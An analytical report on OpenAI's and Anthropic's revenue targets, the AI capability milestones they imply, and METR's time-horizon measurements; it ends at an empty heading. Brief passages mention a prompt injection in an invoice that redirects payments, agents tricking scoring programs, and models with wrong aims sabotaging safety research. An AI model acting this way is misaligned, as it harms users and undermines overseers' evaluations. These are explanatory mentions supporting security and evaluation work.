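# Capability milestones behind AI lab revenue targets for 2027 to 2030

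## How much revenue do OpenAI and Anthropic expect from 2027 to 2030?

OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, about ten times what it expects for 2026, and Anthropic projects $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. They sell the use of these models, but they also need very large sums for computing, and they raise much of that money by telling investors how much revenue they expect. Customers would probably pay the projected amounts only if AI did far more paid work than it does now, so the projections depend on what AI will be able to do, and by when.

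### What a frontier lab sells

The simplest product is a subscription, in which a person or an employer pays a fixed monthly fee to use ChatGPT or Claude. Software companies that build a model into their own products usually pay by the amount they use. Labs measure that use in tokens, the small units of text (a short word or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes.

Agents are a growing part of the business. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A coding agent fixing a fault might read the program, change a few lines, run the tests and try again if they fail. Office agents work in a similar way on spreadsheets, documents and email. Labs sell agents by subscription and by the token, and a long job uses many more tokens than a short chat. OpenAI also sells advertising in ChatGPT, a business that has reached about $3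 billion a year, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report.

### Targets, forecasts and run rates

Press reports mix several kinds of figures, which caused some of the confusion over OpenAI's finances this autumn. Here, a revenue target is a company's own projection of its future sales, either given to investors or found by reporters in company documents. An analyst forecast is a projection by a bank or research firm. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year.

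A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so in a fast-growing company it is higher than the quarterly accounts would suggest. OpenAI's sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Four such quarters would make $40 billion, but the run rate at the end of that quarter was already close to $50 billion because September's sales were well above July's (Dina, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, 2026). The calculation also involves judgement. OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of metered use based on recent data (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). A few weeks of heavy token use can therefore raise the figure for the whole year.

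### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI's longest-range target comes from a July 2026 presentation that the Financial Times obtained in September. It puts revenue at $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of about $840 billion, according to a Chinese summary, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). It puts spending on computing and infrastructure over the same period at about $856 billion, slightly more than total revenue. Even if OpenAI meets every target, it expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030.

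The 2027 target is newer. On December 1, 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI expects about $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times the $35 billion it now expects for 2026. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given investors the same forecast. Because two outlets reported it, the number is fairly reliable as a record of what OpenAI tells investors.

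The $105 billion figure for 2027 doesn't fit the July presentation very well, though. If revenue rises from $105 billion in 2027 to $350 billion in 2030, and growth slows a little each year, as it normally does when a company gets bigger, the five-year total is at least $880 billion. The presentation's total was $840 billion, which would fit a 2027 figure of around $80 billion. OpenAI has probably raised its 2027 target since the summer, in which case the 2030 target may be out of date as well. Rounding in the published figures could account for part of the gap.

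### How OpenAI's run rate came to be $50 billion and $70 billion at once

In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was above $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025. Axios reported at the end of September that the run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that it was approaching $50 billion.

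Part of the trouble is how a lab counts sales made through a partner. In a made-up example, a business pays $100 to use an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and Microsoft passes on $20 of it to OpenAI. OpenAI could count this gross, as $100 of revenue and $80 of cost, or net, as $20 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way.

The August figure included OpenAI's share of such Azure sales, a person with knowledge of the figure later told The Information. OpenAI had stopped receiving that share around April, when it and Microsoft changed their agreement. The Financial Times traced the $70 billion figure to OpenAI's own investors, who had tried to restate the company's sales to compare them directly with Anthropic's. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion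 in revenue*, Nolan's (2026) account of Anthropic's IPO prospectus. If restating OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method adds about $20 billion, then Anthropic presumably counts partners' sales closer to gross and OpenAI counts them closer to net.

The Information heard a different account, which Dina also describes, in which one investor made an estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. The investor may have applied that 70% to the August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. But the August figure already included much of the summer's growth, as well as the old Azure money. If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the end of June. Both explanations may be partly true. Sources also disagree over whether OpenAI itself ever gave investors the higher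 number.

In October, OpenAI told investors that it expected a run rate of $70 billion or more by the end of December, so the same number circulated both as a mistaken figure for September and as a real year-end target.

OpenAI now looks likely to miss that target. Its run rate at the end of November was still $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion, roughly what OpenAI would have reached by then on a steady climb from $50 billion to $70 billion. People familiar with the matter attributed the shortfall to a weak reception of the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. Neither consumers nor businesses raised their spending as OpenAI had hoped.

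The stall puts the 2027 target in doubt but has little effect on the 2026 figure. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects almost $13 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, and a flat run rate of $50 billion would bring in $12.5 billion that quarter.

### Anthropic's target, and Goldman Sachs's forecast

Anthropic projects revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to two people familiar with its finances who spoke to Reuters in August (Wang 2026, *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*). Bankers and investors were using such forecasts to price the company's initial public offering, which took place in November. Wang notes that valuing a company on revenue two years out is unusual, and that buyers accepted it because Anthropic was growing so fast. Its annualized revenue rose from about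 $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026.

Anthropic's past revenue is better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic has filed its accounts with the US securities regulator, as companies must to sell shares to the American public. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025. Of that, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic had projected at least $10.9 billion for that quarter, so it slightly exceeded this one short-range projection. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, up around 47% from the second quarter.

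Goldman Sachs is far more optimistic than Anthropic. The bank's analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, with $586 billion coming from business customers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). They also expect Anthropic to be spending nearly $400 billion a year on computing by then, and to generate free cash flow (cash left over after running costs and investment) only from 2030. Goldman helped lead the share sale, so it had an interest in finding buyers. Its forecast could still be right, but it is a poor guide to what a disinterested analyst would say. At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its valuation when it went public.

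| Company | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | Actual sales | November 2026 | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Run rate | October 2026 | Dina |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Run rate | December 2026 | The News International |
| OpenAI | End of December 2026 | $70 billion or more | Target for the run rate | October 2026 | Dina |
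| OpenAI | 2026 | $36 billion | Revenue target, July presentation | September 2026 | 鲍 |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $35 billion | Revenue target, latest | December 2026 | Dina |
| OpenAI | 2027 | About $105 billion | Revenue target | December 2026 | Dina |
| OpenAI | 2030 | $350 billion | Revenue target | September 2026 | 鲍 |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Actual sales | October 2026 | Nolan |
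| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | About $17 billion | Actual sales | November 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Anthropic | 2028 | $190–200 billion | Revenue target | August 2026 | Wang |
| Anthropic | 2030 | About $685 billion | Analyst forecast (Goldman Sachs) | November 2026 | Stanciuc |

### How fast sales would have to grow

Revenue would have to grow 9.7-fold, or about 77% a year on average, to go from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Under the $105 billion target for 2027, it would nearly triple in the first year and then need to grow about 49% a year through 2030.

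OpenAI's third-quarter sales were nearly three times those of a year before, but the starting point makes tripling in 2027 difficult. If the run rate is still $50 billion when 2027 begins, monthly sales must rise by about 11% every month for the year to total $105 billion, and the run rate at the end of 2027 would be about $175 billion. With no growth from that starting point, sales for the year would be $50 billion, less than half the target. If the run rate were $70 billion at the start of the year, growth of 6% a month would be enough.

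In response, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 3 memo that near-term revenue now matters more than the number of weekly users, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted projects planned around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". This suggests that OpenAI can't be very confident in its own revenue figure for 2030.

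Anthropic needs a smaller increase than OpenAI to reach its target. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to $68 billion, and its 2028 target is 2.8 to 2.9 times that. Reaching the target would take growth of about 15% a quarter, or 75% a year, over the seven or eight quarters from the middle of that quarter to the middle of 2028. The yearly rate is nearly the same as on OpenAI's path to 2030, and the quarterly rate is about a third of what Anthropic has just reported. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, a discussion from before the prospectus came out, similarly concluded that the company was probably on course, because its run rate was then $65 billion, a third of the 2028 projection.

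Growth has slowed quickly, from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is reason for caution. If the growth rate kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, sales would level off at about $85 billion a year, well under half the 2028 target. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and no company could have repeated the second quarter's growth. Still, the target depends on growth settling near 15% a quarter and staying there for almost two years.

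If Anthropic earned $195 billion in 2028, it would have to grow by 87% a year to reach Goldman's forecast of $685 billion in 2030. Its growth would have to speed up after the company had already nearly tripled in size. Goldman's analysts may expect much higher revenue in 2028 than Anthropic does.

Both companies have to commit to spending before they know how much customers will buy. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October listed $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity and equipment. Tully calculates that 70% of that amount can't be canceled, so Anthropic will owe it even if customers don't use the capacity.

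### Who pays now

Businesses supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, published in June, and more than a thousand of them were each spending over $1 million a year. The number of business customers bringing in more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to the prospectus. Morningstar names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the biggest single cause of growth. Goldman's forecast for 2030 keeps about the same mix, with 86% of revenue from businesses, and assumes that Anthropic will sell them far more of the same kind of product.

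Anthropic's revenue base is narrower than its customer count suggests. Five customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of more than $1.5 billion each. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies that also compete with it for users. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, and it presumably can't count on keeping that money.

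OpenAI started with consumers. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but advertising brings in only $3 billion a year, about 6% of the run rate. Business revenue is growing faster than the total. OpenAI told reporters that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, while the total grew by 70%, so the share coming from businesses must have risen by almost a fifth. If it was 40% in June, for example, it was about 47% by the end of September. People familiar with the October forecast of $70 billion also expected business sales to provide most of the growth. OpenAI had sharply cut its prices for businesses to compete with Anthropic and with cheaper open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), so it has to sell more work to bring in the same money.

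OpenAI was already relying on agents for growth before this year's targets. In April 2025 The Information reported that the company expected revenue of more than $125 billion in 2029, with the growth tied to agents and other new products. In *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (2025), the technology writer John Battelle called the forecast a fantasy because OpenAI had earned less than $4 billion in 2024 and would have to double its sales every year for five years. OpenAI now expects to beat that pace, with $35 billion in 2026 compared with the roughly $16 billion that doubling would have produced. If it meets its 2027 target, it will come within about $24 billion of the old 2029 figure two years early.

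## What would AI systems have to do for the targets to be met?

A lab's annual revenue is its number of customers, times the number of tasks each buys in a year, times the price per task. With a subscription, the price per task is the fee divided by the number of tasks the customer uses it for. For OpenAI to reach $350 billion in 2030, or Anthropic $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, at least one of these numbers has to rise a lot, and what AI can do affects how far each can rise.

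### What a customer will pay

Customers won't keep paying more for a task than it is worth to them. Suppose an office worker costs her employer $90,000 a year, or about $45 an hour. An AI subscription at $900 a year pays for itself if it saves her 20 hours, or less than half an hour a week. At $9,000 a year, it has to save her 200 hours, or about four hours a week, after subtracting the time she spends checking its work. Help with emails and summaries might justify the lower price, but to justify the higher one, she would probably have to hand over whole pieces of her job.

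*Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic still earns under $75 a month on average from each person who uses Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organizations, for work other than coding. To add $90 billion a year at that price, Anthropic would need at least 100 million more of these users. At ten times the price, it would need 10 million.

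Competition also pulls prices down towards the cost of computing. If two labs' models do a job equally well, neither can charge much more than the other, however valuable the job is. Anthropic brought in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Nusca, 2026, *What Anthropic's IPO prospectus reveals*). That leaves some room for price cuts, but not much after salaries and other costs.

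Prices per task are already falling. Rijo reports that customers pay 40% less per task with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 5, so they have to buy 67% more tasks for revenue to stay level. They might well do that, since lower prices make more uses worthwhile, but while prices fall, the volume of work has to grow faster than revenue.

### How much today's abilities could supply

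Some future revenue would come from more subscribers or from advertising, which require no new AI abilities. Some would come from wider use of what agents already do, such as a bank giving all its programmers a coding agent that only a tenth of them use now. The rest would have to come from work that AI can't yet do reliably.

OpenAI's run rate is about $50 billion, including $3 billion from advertising. Splitting the other $47 billion evenly between consumers and businesses is a guess, but reasonable given how fast OpenAI's business sales have grown. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an outside estimate, puts Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion at the end of October. If businesses supply 80% of that, they bring in $64 billion and everyone else $16 billion.

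In the generous case, subscription revenue grows 25% a year, business revenue from existing abilities grows 50% a year, and OpenAI meets its goal of $100 billion from advertising in 2030. In the strict case, those growth rates are 10% and 20%, and OpenAI earns only $5.4 billion from advertising. The research firm Emarketer expects the whole AI industry to earn that much from advertising in 2030, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). Growth is calculated to the middle of the target year, and results are rounded to the nearest $5 billion.

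| Source of revenue | OpenAI 2030, generous | OpenAI 2030, strict | Anthropic 2028, generous | Anthropic 2028, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | $50 billion | $35 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Advertising | $100 billion | $5 billion | None | None |
| Wider business use of existing abilities | $100 billion | $45 billion | $125 billion | $85 billion |
| Work AI can't yet do reliably | $100 billion | $265 billion | $45 billion | $90 billion |
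| Target | $350 billion | $350 billion | $195 billion | $195 billion |
| Share from work AI can't yet do reliably | 29% | 76% | 23% | 46% |

Even in the generous case, each company needs about a quarter of its revenue to come from work that AI can't yet do reliably. Anthropic's need is smaller because its current sales are higher and closer to its target. Advertising accounts for more than half of the difference between the two OpenAI cases.

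The growth rates are assumptions. Labs have released new models every few months, so no one knows how fast sales would grow if the models stayed the same. The division between the last two sources is also blurry. An agent that succeeds at a job six times in ten is useful to only some firms, and a small improvement could bring in customers for work it could already sometimes do.

### The capability milestones

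A capability milestone is a kind of work that AI must do, at a stated quality and reliability, for a revenue target to be plausible. Published reports of the two companies' targets don't include capability tests, so the thresholds below are judgments about what buyers would want to see before spending much more.

| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Software projects of several days | Agents finish 80% of projects that take a skilled engineer three working days (24 hours), and the owners accept the code without major rewriting |
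| Complete office deliverables | Professional judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the paid human's on half of all projects, in several different occupations |
| Ordinary software, operated through the screen | Agents finish 95% of hour-long jobs that involve several programs, and do as well when they repeat the same job |
| Safe action on untrusted material | Attackers who know the defenses and can try 100 times succeed in under 1% of test cases |
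| Discoveries someone pays for | Buyers pay at least $3.5 billion a year (1% of OpenAI's 2030 target) for results, through licenses, royalties or research contracts |
| Deployment without redesigning the firm | The typical firm measures higher output per hour within three months, with the same procedures and software as before |

Software is closest to what the labs already sell. At $100 an hour, three days of an engineer's time cost $2,400, so a lab could charge hundreds of dollars for a project of that length, compared with a few dollars for a small fix. The threshold is an 80% success rate because a failed project of this size wastes a lot of the reviewer's time. At 50%, many teams would probably keep giving agents smaller jobs and combining the results themselves.

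Most non-coding revenue would have to come from complete deliverables, such as a financial model and the memo explaining it. A draft that an analyst has to rebuild saves some typing but doesn't change how many analysts a firm needs or how much it will pay for AI. The systems would also have to produce complete work in several occupations, because a lab could do very well on one kind of document and still have a small market.

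Many firms also run old programs that other software can't connect to. An agent that handles insurance claims might have to read a form in one window, look up the policy in a second and type the result into a third. The threshold is higher here than for software projects because these jobs change records that other people rely on, and a wrong entry may go unnoticed for months.

An agent's other abilities are worth less if it can't act safely on untrusted material. Emails, web pages and invoices often come from strangers and may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent act against its user's wishes. An invoice could include an instruction to send future payments to a different bank account, for example. A firm that can't rule this out will have a person approve the agent's payments, and will pay less for the agent. The test allows 100 tries because sending another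 email costs an attacker almost nothing.

AI that made scientific discoveries would let a lab sell the results as well as access to its models. Anthropic's founders write in their letter to investors, which Nusca quotes, that they want to "open new frontiers of discovery", but this may bring in little revenue this decade. When a chemist uses Claude to write up experiments, her spending counts as revenue from office work.

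The last milestone is faster adoption. Anthropic has about twenty months until the middle of 2028, so a customer that needs two years to reorganize its work around agents would arrive too late to help. A capability surplus, meaning more ability than a task strictly needs, could shorten the wait. An agent with this surplus could work with a firm's untidy files and unwritten rules, so the firm wouldn't have to fix them first.

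A company might not need to pass all of these thresholds. Anthropic could perhaps close its gap of $45 billion to $90 billion with software and office deliverables alone, if customers trust the agents enough to give them access. OpenAI's gap in the strict case is $265 billion, more than three times Anthropic's current sales, and it's hard to see OpenAI adding that much revenue unless it passes most of the thresholds.

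### What the labs say their revenue depends on

Anthropic puts great weight on AI that does AI research, an ability it doesn't plan to sell directly. The main source is its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. In his paraphrase, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks the company plays down the dangers involved.

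Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a closed loop, in which each version of Claude could improve the next, as the last of several stages. Until 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand. They then began to paste in short pieces from chatbots, and later used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The loop would close if agents could also build and train models. Anthropic writes that it hasn't reached this stage and that reaching it isn't inevitable.

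Automating AI research would help revenue by speeding up progress toward the other milestones. It could also lower the computing cost of each task, and it would keep a lab ahead of its competitors, which protects its profit margin.

Some of this speed-up has already happened. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but its models' rate of improvement has increased less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data (Zinner, 2026, *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*). Most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. With much less confidence, they attribute perhaps 80% of the speed-up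 to AI.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. The threshold is met when a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10 to state that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

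Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed it by mid-July.

An investor can't easily check how these expectations fit with the revenue target. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it means, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may also add less revenue than it seems to, because much office work isn't well specified.

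Recent sales also suggest that faster research doesn't quickly lead to faster growth. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when METR thinks the company's research was speeding up. Mowshowitz blames a period in which its models compared poorly with rivals' models in practice. Users disliked several Opus releases, he writes, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right, a lab's revenue depends on being ahead of competitors as well as on improving its models.

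Using models to build later models also carries a risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Models that pursued the wrong aims could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. A lab that relies on this loop for its revenue would then be selling products with those weaknesses.

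OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so less information is available. Its 2025 forecast, which Battelle doubted, counted on agents and new products. By July 2026, OpenAI planned to get about a third of its future revenue from advertising, according to TechSpot. Subscriptions and business sales would still have to bring in about $250 billion a year by 2030, more than five times what they bring in now.

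### Could advertising, higher prices or wider adoption be enough?

A revenue target doesn't logically require AI systems to have any particular ability. A company can sell more advertising, charge more or sign up more customers, and its targets may not come from a plan for its technology. OpenAI has a reason to choose a high number, since it plans to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026), which calls the figures unverified. The targets depend on particular abilities only if advertising, higher prices and more customers can't bring in enough revenue without them.

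In July 2026, analysts disagreed widely about how much AI companies would earn from advertising. New Street Research, which advises investors, projected that ChatGPT would earn more than $100 billion a year from advertising in less than four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026). Eleven days later, TechSpot reported that Emarketer thought OpenAI could miss its 2026 advertising target of $2.5 billion by 90%. Emarketer expected the entire AI industry, including Google and Microsoft, to earn $1 billion from advertising in 2026.

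The forecast for 2026 already looks much too low. Missing the target by 90% would mean earning $250 million from advertising, which OpenAI now earns in a month at its current rate of $3 billion a year. It may still miss the $2.5 billion target, since it only started showing advertisements this year. If sales grew steadily from zero, the total for 2026 would be $1.5 billion or less.

New Street could still be wrong about 2030, despite Emarketer's mistake. To reach $100 billion that year, OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to grow 33-fold, more than doubling every year. OpenAI now earns about $2.50 a year from advertising for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. It would need to earn $83 per user, or half that if the number of users doubled. Emarketer's analysts call the goal possible but highly unlikely. One way to reach it would be for advertisers to abandon search engines, social media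 and other established channels for chatbots.

Advertising may also grow too late to contribute much to the 2027 target. If it grew at a steady rate from $3 billion now to $100 billion in 2030, it would bring in about $5 billion in 2027, or 5% of OpenAI's $105 billion target for that year. Advertising revenue may depend on what AI systems can do, because an advertisement is worth more if an agent can go on to book the hotel or buy the shoes. To do that, the agent must be able to operate ordinary websites safely.

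Higher prices look like a weak substitute for new abilities, at least for now. OpenAI has cut its prices for businesses, and Anthropic's customers pay less per task than they did with the previous model. A lab could charge more for more valuable work, but its systems would need new abilities to do that work.

Wider adoption is more promising. In the generous case, neither company would need new abilities to meet its targets if business revenue from existing ones grew about 80% a year instead of 50%. OpenAI's business revenue run rate doubled in one quarter this summer, and many firms have barely started using agents, so 80% growth in a year is conceivable.

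But this growth came while the models were improving, and OpenAI's sales stalled when its latest model disappointed customers. If a lab's models stopped improving, competitors and cheaper open-weight models would catch up and push its prices down. If prices fell another 40% in a year, revenue growth of 80% would require customers to buy three times as many tasks. Anthropic might get most of the way to its 2028 target by selling more tasks at lower prices, because it has less than two years to go and already sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI would have to keep this up until 2030 and also build one of the world's largest advertising businesses.

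## How long a task can AI agents complete, and how fast is that growing?

The best AI agents can finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, and the length of task they can manage has been doubling every four to seven months. These figures come from METR, the nonprofit that studied the pace of research at Anthropic. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. This is the closest public measure of the software milestone, which is 80% success on projects that take an engineer three working days.

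### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. A typical task is to write a function that passes a set of tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task usually gets about four attempts.

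METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow worker less weight than an ordinary average does. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.

Next, an agent attempts the same tasks, with six separate runs at each. METR's staff check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. They then fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped line) that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

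ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. More capable agents have a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. If β is 0.69, the odds halve each time the task length doubles. An agent with even odds (50%) on two-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 (67%) on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is half an hour.

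The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. An agent that runs all night may still have a short horizon. METR also doesn't count a batch of small jobs as one long task, so 1,000 one-hour math problems still count as one-hour tasks.

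A 50% success rate can reflect consistent success at some tasks and consistent failure at others. GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A customer could therefore learn by trial which jobs to give an agent.

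### How fast the horizon has grown

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
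| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from the enlarged task set that METR introduced in January 2026. In May, METR published the estimate for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's data at the time showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. With the January 2026 tasks, METR still gets a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, which it rounds to seven months. Measured from 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, and from 2024 it is 89 days. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 7.

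Some of the recent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the measured growth between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Still, the horizon has recently grown faster than an informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out with about five (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

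### Why the measure ran out of room

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Its January set has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Once an agent succeeds at nearly everything shorter, its score depends on a few long tasks, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

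Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. At $100 an hour, paying four engineers to attempt one month-long task would cost about $67,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $2 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks and replacing failed attempts. Labs would probably release better models before the engineers finished.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models on sale, probably have horizons above the 16-hour limit of the January tasks, so measuring them on those tasks would not be very informative. If the trend held, the 50% horizon grew from 16 hours to roughly 32 to 50 hours in the seven months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2.

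### What METR and others have used since

METR changed its tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

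Models have improved at this kind of work too. METR now rates Opus 5.5's evaluation designs as "borderline above the bar", while designs from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain hard to establish a trend for work that is difficult to check, which includes much office work.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rather than measuring tasks in human time. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR drew on this index to find that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. The index can cover much more than software, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that its units are harder to interpret. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's finding because Anthropic redacted more than half of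 the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR has also begun to compare models by how much they speed up the people using them. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training it further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times between models released four months apart. But the pilot used only one task and had no group working without AI, so it is a weaker guide to productivity than METR's trials with developers.

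### Objections to METR's numbers

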